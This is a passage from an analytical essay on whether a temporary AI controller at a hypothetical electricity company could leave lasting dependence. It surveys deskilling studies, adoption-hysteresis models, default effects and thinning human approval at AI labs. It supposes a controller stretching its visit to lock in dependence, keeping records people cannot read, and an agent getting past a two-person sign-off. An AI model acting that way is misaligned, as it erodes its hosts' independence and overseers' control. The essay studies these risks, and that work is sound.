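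The guided tutor prevented the loss but did not improve exam results, even though practice scores were much higher. Other work suggests that people can also learn from hints. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports that, among 274 people given maths problems, those who got hints written by ChatGPT learned more than those who got no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) examines an AI mentoring programme in which the AI is not allowed to give answers, and concludes that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning.

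Bastani's students were still learning the material, so the chatbot deprived them of a skill they might have gained, not one they already had. The same could happen to an operator who joined the electricity company during the controller's 20-week visit. Someone who had been clearing faults for 20 years would already have the skill, so the study's result may not apply to them.

### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

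The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

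In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The rules of a trial set which days the system was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

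That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. They had found adenomas at least as often before the AI arrived, but a manager who compared only the days with AI and the days without it would think the system was helping.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when working alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. If this is the cause, the doctors may have known as much as ever about what an adenoma looks like but searched less carefully.

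There are serious reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. The study compared the two periods without randomisation. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may therefore have seen different kinds of patients and been more rushed. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

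The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The doctors also did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, averaging 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

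A Norwegian trial tested something closer to an invited intervention, because it removed the AI completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

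Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, so any loss of attention may last only as long as the AI remains part of the routine. That would reassure a host whose controller has left.

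However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last periods. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

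The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen discusses. It found that detection rates without AI did not fall after AI came into use. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years.

### What customer-support agents kept

In some jobs, people get better at working alone after using AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the gradual rollout of an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and most of the benefit went to less experienced and less skilled agents.

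The assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, which showed what the agents could do without it. According to *The Economics of Generative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who had never had it. They also did better without it than they had before it came, which is the opposite of dependence.

In a summary of the study, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) writes that the gains during outages were largest among agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions most closely. This also appears to conflict with Liu's results, since the people who relied most directly on the AI's answers in the fractions experiment did worst.

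One possible explanation is that a suggested reply demonstrates more of the skill than the answer to a fraction problem does. Someone who copies "7/15" into a box learns nothing about subtracting fractions. The assistant had learned from successful conversations, so it could show a new agent how the best agents handled a particular complaint. An agent who sent the reply and saw it work could use it again when the complaint came back.

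The agents who followed the suggestions closely may also have been the keenest to learn, so doing so may not have caused all of the gain. Outages are also temporary, so these results can't show how much the agents would remember six months after losing the assistant for good.

The most skilled agents gained little from the assistant, presumably because it was teaching them what they already knew. They became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A controller more capable than everyone at the host could teach even the best operators something, provided it showed them how it did the work.

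### Confidence in one's own judgment

There is less evidence that help makes people doubt themselves, and Bastani's results suggest that it can make them overconfident. Students who had used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had used the guided tutor thought they had done better than the control group, although they hadn't. An overconfident operator might call for help too late, after trying and failing to fix a fault.

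Liu and colleagues suggest that people need to struggle with problems alone to find out what they can do. If so, an operator who has had a lot of help might overestimate or underestimate their own ability. Of these two errors, only underestimation would lead them to make more requests.

Some people hand their judgment over to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

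Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a conversation often doesn't show what someone's values are, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning that an exchange could lead to it. They compare this with the potential a doctor has to disempower a patient, since the doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. A doctor who acts in the patient's interests, as the patient sees them, does not disempower the patient.

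The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgments in none. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

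These figures are hard to apply to a control room. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Technical work seems to give people fewer occasions to hand over personal judgments.

The definition also leaves out much of what matters for request-gated authority. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By the same reasoning, an electricity company that had forgotten how to restore power might not count as disempowered, even though it would have to keep calling the controller, so long as it knew it had lost the skill and called because it wanted the power back on.

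The researchers rated reliance on AI separately, on a scale that ends with people who cannot function without it. Conversations with higher reliance had higher rates of potential disempowerment. But a single conversation can't show whether someone relied on the AI because earlier help had weakened them or because they had always found the task difficult.

### Knowledge that no single operator has

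A company can lose the ability to work alone even if all its staff remain as skilled and confident as before. Suppose that, before the controller's visit, one senior operator at the electricity company knew which old switches tended to stick and which substations could safely carry extra load. When her colleagues needed to reroute power, they asked her. During the 20 weeks, they asked the controller instead.

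She retired in the twelfth week, and the company saw no need to replace her. The manual for rerouting power also went out of date, because the controller didn't use it. After the controller left, the remaining operators could still have passed any skills test they had passed a year earlier. But when a fault required rerouting, they had nobody to ask.

Each of these decisions was reasonable while the controller was there, and the first one saved a salary. Reversing them would take longer than making them, because the company would have to find someone with the same experience or let its own staff acquire it during real faults.

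The experiments with fractions, exams and colonoscopies can't reveal this kind of loss because they test people one at a time. The company could look for it by checking its records for who has left since the controller arrived and when anyone last revised the manual.

### From a fractions test to a control room

Together, the studies suggest that help does most damage when it replaces the part of a task that people would otherwise practise and gives them nothing they can reuse. A controller that repairs faults itself and reports only that they are fixed could do more damage than a chatbot that gives answers, because the operators might never see how the repair was done. If it explained each repair, or gave hints and let the operators carry it out, they might be more capable after the visit than before it. This would take longer, and a company that calls for help during a power cut will usually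 want the power restored first.

Professionals may lose less ability than the participants in Liu's experiments did. Those participants had no training in the task and nothing at stake, and they were tested within minutes of losing the AI, whereas an operator has years of practice and a job to keep. The Norwegian doctors are a better comparison, and they showed no clear loss.

But those doctors went straight back to performing colonoscopies by hand, so they practised regularly after the AI had gone. An operator may see a particular major fault only once in several years. If the controller handles it that time, the operator could go a decade without practising. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed.

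These studies measured how well people manage alone but not how often they ask for help, which we can only guess from the results. When Liu's participants skipped a problem, they moved on to the next one, whereas an operator who gives up on a fault can call the controller.

Before the visit, the electricity company made 20 requests a month for 100 faults, so suppose its operators fixed the other 80 themselves. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the operators' ability to fix faults fell by the same proportion, a rough guess is that they would fix about 63 alone and make 37 requests. They actually make 80, so lost skill is probably not the whole explanation. However, if working alone was only slightly easier than calling for many faults, even a small loss of skill could lead operators to call about a large number of them.

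## When does a temporary intervention end in lasting dependence?

When the controller left the electricity company, the operators again had to choose between clearing a fault alone and calling for help. Six months later the company still makes 80 requests, though one might expect the operators to have got back into practice within a few months and the number to have fallen towards 20. Either the operators are recovering slowly, or they have settled into a routine that will last until something disrupts it.

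### Slow recovery and hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis if removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state. A thermostat does this by design. Suppose it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, and the room is at 19 with the heating off. Someone opens a window, the room cools to 17, and the heating starts. They shut the window and the room warms to 19 again, but now the heating is on. At 19 degrees the heating can be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 18 or 20.

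Slow recovery is different from lasting dependence. A rusty operator who practises every week will eventually get back to normal, so the company only has to wait. Waiting does not help if the rustiness itself keeps the operator from practising.

### A group of people who copy each other

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models this second possibility. Each member of a large group does a task either alone or with AI. Working alone yields s, the person's own skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Working with AI yields b, which is the same for everyone.

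A person's skill grows towards 1 while they work alone and shrinks towards 0 while they rely on AI. If both rates are 0.2 a week, an expert who starts relying on AI loses half their skill in about three and a half weeks, and someone with no skill who starts working alone takes equally long to reach 0.5.

Every so often (once a week, in Lambiotte's illustration) each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person copies them with probability

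1/2 + (β/2) × (colleague's payoff − own payoff)

where β, the strength of selection, is 0.8. With b = 0.6, an AI user who looks at an expert earning 1 switches with probability 0.66, and an expert who looks at an AI user switches with probability 0.34. People therefore drift towards whatever pays better, but they often get it wrong. They also can't copy a colleague's skill. An AI user who switches because an expert is doing well earns only what their own rusty skill is worth.

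Averaging over the group gives an equation for x, the share of people who use AI:

rate of change of x = (revision rate) × β × x(1 − x) × (b − m)

The revision rate is how often people reconsider, and m is the average skill of those who still work alone. AI use spreads when its payoff is higher than the average payoff among those people, and shrinks when it is lower.

### Why leaving is harder than joining

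Suppose everyone is an expert, so m = 1, and one person tries AI. The equation implies that AI use spreads only if b is above 1, so experts won't take up AI that does the job worse than they do.

Suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that they have no skill left, and one person goes back to working alone. This person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns nothing at first, so colleagues see little worth copying. The holdout's skill grows if they persist, but every week they may give up. Working alone spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when a holdout's average skill while holding out exceeds b.

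That average is easy to find in the limit of weak selection, where payoffs have almost no effect on whom people copy. A holdout then gives up with probability 1/2 at each weekly review, so they leave at a rate of 0.5 a week while their skill grows at 0.2 a week. Their average skill is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. If ρ stands for twice the skill rate divided by the revision rate, the threshold for returning is

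ρ / (1 + ρ)

and ρ here is 0.4. At β = 0.8 the threshold is slightly higher, 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up first and leave a more skilled group behind.

Experts adopt AI only when its value rises above 1, but dependent users abandon it only when its value falls below 0.32. Between these values, a group can stay either expert or dependent. If skills never eroded, both thresholds would be 1.

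At b = 0.6, a group of experts earns 1 each and a group of dependent users earns 0.6 each for the same task. The users would be better off if they all went back to working alone and kept at it, but whoever switches first would initially earn nothing, so it makes sense for each of them to keep using AI. Similarly, under request-gated authority, each operator's request could be reasonable, and the company could still end up worse off, even with the controller's help, than before the controller came.

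### How long a visit has to last

Lambiotte then varies the benefit of AI, b, over time. For a group that mostly works alone, b starts at 0.6, rises to 1.2 for a time, and then falls back to 0.6. He mentions a period of low prices, but the pattern also fits a controller's visit. While the controller is in the control room, operators can hand it a fault without fees or paperwork. Afterwards, the usual fees and paperwork return.

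In the simulations, people choose between the two ways of working at random in 2% of reviews, because a group made up entirely of experts would otherwise have no AI user to copy. This narrows the range in which both states last to between 0.48 and 0.82, which still includes 0.6.

With both skill rates at 0.2 a week, the result depended on a week or two. None of the 20 simulated groups stayed with AI after a 15-week boost. After 16 weeks 30% did, and after 17 weeks all of them did. Lambiotte defines the critical duration as the point at which half the groups stay, and it gets shorter as skills erode faster:

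critical duration ≈ 9.1 + 1.4 × (revision rate / erosion rate)

This is a curve fitted to simulations, and it is slightly off in places. The table assumes that people reconsider weekly and relearn at 0.2 a week.

| Erosion rate per week | Time to lose half one's skill | Critical duration, formula | Critical duration, simulated | Does a 20-week visit lock in AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 weeks | 37 weeks | 37 weeks | No |
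| 0.1 | 7 weeks | 23 weeks | 21 weeks | No |
| 0.2 | 3.5 weeks | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.7 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | Yes |

A weekly review is plausible for the electricity company because, if 20 operators share its 100 faults a month, each chooses about five times a month whether to work alone or call. If people reconsidered once a month, the durations would be in months, and even the shortest one Lambiotte simulated, 11 months, would far exceed 20 weeks. Lock-in is also slower when people experiment less often. When they chose at random in 0.5% of reviews instead of 2%, the critical duration rose from 16 weeks to about 24.

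The narrow margin matters if the controller has any reason to want another invitation. In the simulated case, a controller due to leave after 15 weeks could create lasting dependence just by finding two more weeks of useful work, without sabotaging anything or misleading anyone. The company's records would show a job that slightly overran.

### Relearning, and who still has the skill

How quickly a skill erodes affects how long a visit must last, but not whether a fully dependent group can return. A holdout starts from zero either way, so the group's return depends on how fast holdouts relearn. In Lambiotte's simulations, raising the erosion rate from 0.1 to 0.4 did not change the return threshold, while doubling the relearning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49.

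That would still not free a group at b = 0.6. By the weak-selection formula, ρ would have to be 1.5, which means relearning at 0.75 a week, almost four times the original rate. Retraining alone would have to be very effective to achieve this. If the company also made calls less attractive, b would be lower and retraining would not have to raise the relearning rate as much.

Before a group becomes fully dependent, its future also depends on which people have kept their skill. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70% used AI, b was 0.6 and each person was either fully skilled or completely unskilled. The groups usually went back to working alone if the skilled share of those working alone was greater than about

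1.13 − 0.80 × (skilled share of AI users)

If the group is scaled down to 100 operators, 30 work alone and 70 use AI. Suppose 60 are skilled. If 27 of the skilled operators work alone and 33 use AI, the skilled share is 0.90 among those working alone and 0.47 among those using AI. The formula requires 0.75, so the group returns to working alone. If 9 of the skilled operators work alone and 51 use AI, the shares are 0.30 and 0.73. The formula requires 0.55, and everyone ends up using AI.

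Both groups have the same average skill and AI use, so a company that looked only at its staff's average test score would miss the difference. A unit of skill held by someone who works without AI had about three times the influence of a unit held by an AI user. Colleagues can see how well a skilled person does without AI, whereas a skilled AI user earns no more than an unskilled one and is losing skill. This makes the retirement of the company's senior operator look more serious, because she was one of the few people whose results could have shown the others that working without the controller was worthwhile.

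### Crowding and a floor under skill

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues independently developed a very similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026). Their model also includes crowding: AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because the results look alike. Crowding discourages further adoption, so skill erosion creates two lasting states only if its effect outweighs that of crowding.

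Frigerio and colleagues first simplify by giving everyone who works alone the average skill of the whole population. As the benefit of AI rises, the population jumps to high use at about 0.925, and as the benefit falls, it jumps back only at about 0.325. When they follow each person's skill separately, with skills changing about as fast as people switch between working alone and using AI, the thresholds are about 0.96 and 0.79. The gap between the thresholds shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17, so much of the apparent lock-in came from the averaging. It shrinks because people who keep working alone also keep their skill, and so remain worth copying.

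Crowding of this kind probably matters little to an electricity company, because its customers don't need it to restore their power in an original way. It matters more that Frigerio and colleagues allow for a floor below which a person's skill never falls, however long they rely on AI. Suppose experienced operators always keep at least 0.7 of full skill. At b = 0.6, from the first day, even the least practiced of them would do better alone than by calling, and the group would go back to working alone without any help.

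Experienced staff may lose skill only down to a certain level, and this may be the best reason to doubt that skill loss alone could trap them. The Polish doctors' detection rate, for example, fell by about a fifth. The remaining skill would give less protection on rare and difficult faults, where someone slightly out of practice might fail completely.

### A single user with a tool always at hand

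People can also become dependent without copying anyone. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) describes one person whose competence grows with the steps they do themselves and declines with the steps they hand to a tool. They hand over more when the tool is easily available and when their competence has dropped below a certain level.

As the tool's availability rises from 0 to 1, a well-trained user stays competent until availability reaches about 0.87, when their competence collapses to about 0.07. It returns only when availability falls below about 0.38. If someone never learned the task before using the tool, their competence collapses at an availability of about 0.38. An operator hired during the controller's visit would therefore be at much greater risk than one with 20 years' experience.

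Experience protects people only if they can follow what the tool is doing. Krakauer defines a tool's transparency as the fraction of its working that a user can reconstruct, and below a certain level of transparency, competence collapses however skilled the user was. His examples are a map, which people can learn from, and satellite navigation, which doesn't show how it chose the route. A controller far more capable than its operators could easily fall below this level unless it explained itself.

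The model implies a full recovery if availability falls to zero, but revoking the controller's access to the company does not stop the company from calling it back. If one phone call brings the controller back within the hour, it is almost as available to an operator as before. A rule that makes a controller leave promptly and return promptly could keep availability above 0.38 the whole time.

### Keeping a fifth of the work free of AI

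*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents the least hopeful of these models. It differs mainly in how people relearn. In Lambiotte and Krakauer's model, people with the least skill regain it fastest because they have the most to regain. Park and colleagues instead make learning proportional to the skill a person already has, plus a constant of 0.01, so someone who has lost nearly all their skill hardly improves even if the AI disappears.

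Which assumption is right probably depends on whether the skill is lost or only hard to retrieve. Krakauer cites a distinction from the psychology of disuse between how well something is stored in memory and how easily a person can retrieve it. An operator who cleared faults for 20 years may feel lost on the first day back and be fine within a week. A week would not be enough for someone who never learned the job, or for a company whose only expert had retired.

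In a simulation by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised the level at which skill settled from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly report this as preserving 92% more capability, but the figure is easy to misread because 0.305 is still less than a third of full skill and well below 0.5, which they treat as the threshold for resilience. Only a 40% requirement exceeded that threshold, at 0.528.

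The simulation also assumed that AI was available 95% of the time, indefinitely. A company that has a controller for only 20 weeks might need much less protected practice to avoid lasting dependence, but the simulation can't be used to estimate how much less.

### What researchers have measured

Lambiotte states that his model has "no calibration against data", and most of the numbers in the other three are also illustrative. The erosion rate is the best measured. Krakauer estimates it from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a review that pooled 189 data points on people who had stopped using a skill. He finds half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones.

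A half-life of 48 days corresponds to an erosion rate of about 0.1 a week. At that rate, the critical duration in the table above is 21 to 23 weeks, so the company's 20-week visit would be slightly too short to cause lasting dependence. For physical skills, the formula gives a critical duration of about 40 weeks.

A newer and much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), suggests still slower erosion. It combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and finds that people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and 13 months when measured by speed. The accuracy figure implies an erosion rate of roughly 0.025 a week. That rate is outside the range of Lambiotte's simulations, but extrapolating his formula to it gives a critical duration of more than a year.

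However, this review covers only skills with a physical component. The dissertation behind it, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), excludes tests such as reciting the steps of a procedure. Using a screen of alarms to work out which line has failed is mostly mental, so the 48-day figure is probably the better guide for a control room, even though it comes from fewer and older studies. Both reviews also cover people who stopped using a skill, whereas an operator who watches a controller clear faults might forget more slowly, or might pick up bad habits.

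Park and colleagues estimate forgetting rates directly from studies of AI and automation, but I would not put much weight on the results. Each rate comes from a single measurement, which they acknowledge leaves no data to test the model. Their rate for education uses the 17% exam gap among Turkish students with a plain chatbot, but those students were still learning the material, so the gap does not measure forgetting. Their rate for aviation treats 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% loss of skill.

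At the measured rates, 20 weeks is probably too short for skill loss alone to lock the company in, though the margin is uncomfortably small for cognitive skills. The margin also depends on how quickly experienced workers regain a lost skill, which none of the four papers measures. Reviews of skill decay usually treat relearning as a complication in measuring retention. *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends separating the two, because people start to improve again as soon as someone tests them.

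Companies could measure how often people reconsider their way of working. Frigerio and colleagues show that their version of ρ equals 0.69 times how long people typically stick to one way of working, divided by the half-life of the skill. Companies could get the first number from usage logs and the second by testing people without AI. If operators stuck to one way of working for about 60 days and the half-life was 48 days, ρ would be about 0.87.

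Nobody has yet shown directly that the loop exists. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. It comes from aviation, where pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the autopilot. He proposes making a tool more available to a group of people and then less available, to see whether their competence returns at the level of availability where they lost it or only at a much lower one.

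### From simulated populations to one control room

None of these models describes a single invited controller. Only Krakauer's allows for AI that teaches its users. In the other three, using AI can only erode a person's skill, so they can't account for the customer-support agents who got better at working without it. If a controller taught operators in the same way, a longer intervention would leave the company less dependent.

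The simulated groups are also large, from 100 people to tens of thousands, and they have no managers. In a room of 20 operators, two or three stubborn ones could be enough to bring the others back to unaided work. A manager could also end the stalemate by telling everyone to switch back at the same time. The company would have to put up with slower repairs for some weeks, and its customers would have longer power cuts.

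If the controller outperforms the company's best operators even after fees and delays, b stays above 1 and there is no hysteresis to explain. The operators would rightly keep calling it even if they had lost none of their skills.

The models also assume that a call is worth no more after the visit than before it. Suppose the controller leaves behind a form that makes calling so easy that b rises permanently from 0.6 to 0.85. In Lambiotte's simulations with 2% random choices, a group that mostly works alone cannot last when b is above 0.82. The operators would gradually switch to calling, even if the visit had been too short for them to forget anything.

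## How do changed defaults and workflows make the next invitation easier?

Suppose that, since the visit, the electricity company's incident form has had the controller's name already filled in under outside help, just as the office's purchasing form has the consultant's firm. Researchers have studied for decades how many people change such defaults, often in decisions about pensions and organ donation.

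### Why people leave the box as it is

A default is the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may feel that they already have the pre-selected option, so changing it feels like giving something up.

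An operator could keep the controller's name on the form for all three reasons. Deleting it means thinking of someone else to call. The controller added the name and clears faults better than anyone in the building, so the entry looks like expert advice. After a few months, staff see it as a normal part of the form, especially if they never saw the old one.

The best-known figures on defaults come from organ donation. In countries where people are donors unless they object, the percentage registered is in the high nineties, compared with the tens where people have to sign up. These countries differ in other ways too, and the high figures include people who have never thought about donating. In a pension study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, employees were 50% more likely to join a savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

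Automatic enrollment raises pension participation partly by getting people to join sooner. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs participation among workers whose employer had not enrolled them automatically. About 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two and 80% after 20, which means many joined on their own, but later than a default would have enrolled them.

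The long-run effect on saving is smaller still. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine US pension plans and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Employees changed jobs and often withdrew their savings when they left, and only 40% accepted the first automatic increase in their contributions. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, the estimated gain at firms that introduced automatic enrolment and automatic increases together fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers replaced optimistic assumptions with employees' actual behaviour.

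The incident form would probably lose less of its effect when people leave. Someone who changes jobs leaves the old pension default behind, but when an operator leaves the electricity company, a successor inherits the form. The refused increases are more encouraging for the company because they suggest that people override a default when it visibly costs them money. But an operator who accepts the controller's name doesn't pay the bill, so they may have less reason to override the default.

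### The dispute over how much defaults matter

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative.

To find out why, the researchers had two people rate how strongly each default suggested a recommendation, saved effort or seemed to be the status quo. Defaults that looked like recommendations or the status quo had larger effects, although the status quo finding weakened in a stricter analysis. Saving effort made no measurable difference, perhaps because few of the studies had varied the effort much. Institutions sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile, for instance, used to let people opt out of organ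 donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

A larger review, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), covered nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. It pooled 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) argued that most of this effect came from researchers publishing the nudges that worked and not the ones that failed. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.04.

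For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the correction reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 using only each study's most precise result. Both uncertainty ranges run from zero to more than 0.4, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided.

The dispute has continued. The correction assumes that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. Most published effects are small and positive, with a few large ones, so a bell curve that fits them is centred near zero and implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that there may instead be few harmful nudges, and that the data can't show which explanation is right. Its own method gives an average of 0.37, but it uses only the positive results, so this isn't an average for all nudges, including those that backfired.

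The blog Data Colada had already criticised both sides for averaging studies that differ so much. Maier and colleagues agree in their response, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, that these differences matter. They also allowed in their original commentary that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't.

The electricity company can see what is at stake by putting these estimates into its own figures. Suppose its operators used to tick a box to refer 20 of each month's 100 faults, and the box now comes already ticked. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a standard conversion between effect sizes and percentages. If d is the effect size, the conversion gives

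new share = sin²(arcsin √0.20 + d/2)

| Estimate | Effect size | Referrals a month |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, average of 58 results | 0.68 | 52 |
| Structural nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 | 47 |
| All nudges, positive effects only | 0.37 | 36 |
| Structural nudges, corrected, most precise results | 0.23 | 30 |
| Structural nudges, corrected, all results | 0.12 | 25 |

Even the largest estimate leaves the company well short of its 80 requests. The lowest would add only five, an increase it could easily attribute to a bad month. Maier's correction doesn't directly refute the 0.68 figure, because it concerns a different collection of studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own collection for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

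The effect may be towards the upper end in a control room, where an operator with a thousand homes without power has little time to reconsider a ticked box. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) tested time pressure in four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. They found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer.

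Telling the operators about the change may not help much. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of this research, concludes that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they know about it, but that it matters whether they already wanted the option. The ticked box would therefore have the most effect on faults the operators were already tempted to refer.

### Small changes that add up

A changed default could make it easier to invite the AI controller again. So could changes to records and approvals, because they also affect how calling the controller compares with working alone.

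Consider again the operator for whom a call is as much of a burden as three hours of work, while doing the job alone takes two and a half hours. Suppose that having the controller's name on the form saves 15 minutes of looking for a contractor, and that removing a manager's approval saves another 20. Both changes make asking easier. The controller has also kept the fault records in a format that it reads easily but people don't. This makes working alone harder, because the operator needs 20 more minutes to decode them.

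| Change | Cost of calling (minutes) | Cost of working alone (minutes) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 150 | Work alone |
| Name already on the form | 165 | 150 | Work alone |
| Approval removed | 160 | 150 | Work alone |
| Records hard to read | 180 | 170 | Work alone |
| All three | 145 | 170 | Call |

Any two of these changes together are enough to make the operator call for help, though no single one is. A manager who reviewed them one at a time could correctly judge each one harmless by itself and still end up with an operator who calls for help with every fault of this kind.

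In the table, the 20 minutes spent on approval also count entirely as waste. But when the company removes the approval, it loses a manager who could have said no, and who may have used some of that time to ask whether the operator had tried the obvious repair or whether a colleague could help.

### Why approvals disappear

The faster the controller works, the more tempting it becomes to remove the manager's approval. Suppose a repair takes 100 minutes from the operator's request, including 20 for the approval. Removing the approval saves a fifth of the time. If a newer version of the controller does the other 80 minutes of work in five, the repair takes 25 minutes, and removing the approval cuts that to five, even though the approval is as useful as before.

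Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that it applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, first the work itself, then reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for a person. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026.

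At these companies, human review often comes after AI review. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people examine about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one in a million.

The review could be good despite the tiny share, because most of the records are probably harmless and a good filter might send people the 50 that matter most. But Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review steps, so outsiders can't tell how good the review is. The companies also chose which figures to release, and Pistillo and colleagues use those figures to argue for mandatory reporting. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

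None of these companies operates under request-gated authority, but their experience is relevant because a host could keep its approval rule and still lose most of the human judgment behind it. If the electricity company let an AI system decide which requests a manager needed to see, the manager might see only one a month.

An approval can also fail even when everyone follows the procedure. Wang and colleagues point out that when Amazon's coding agent Kiro got past the two-person sign-off, it had inherited both the engineer's access and the engineer's place in the approval process, although the engineer was no longer making the decision. The disruption that followed was at least the second of its kind in a matter of months, and Amazon tightened the requirements only afterwards.

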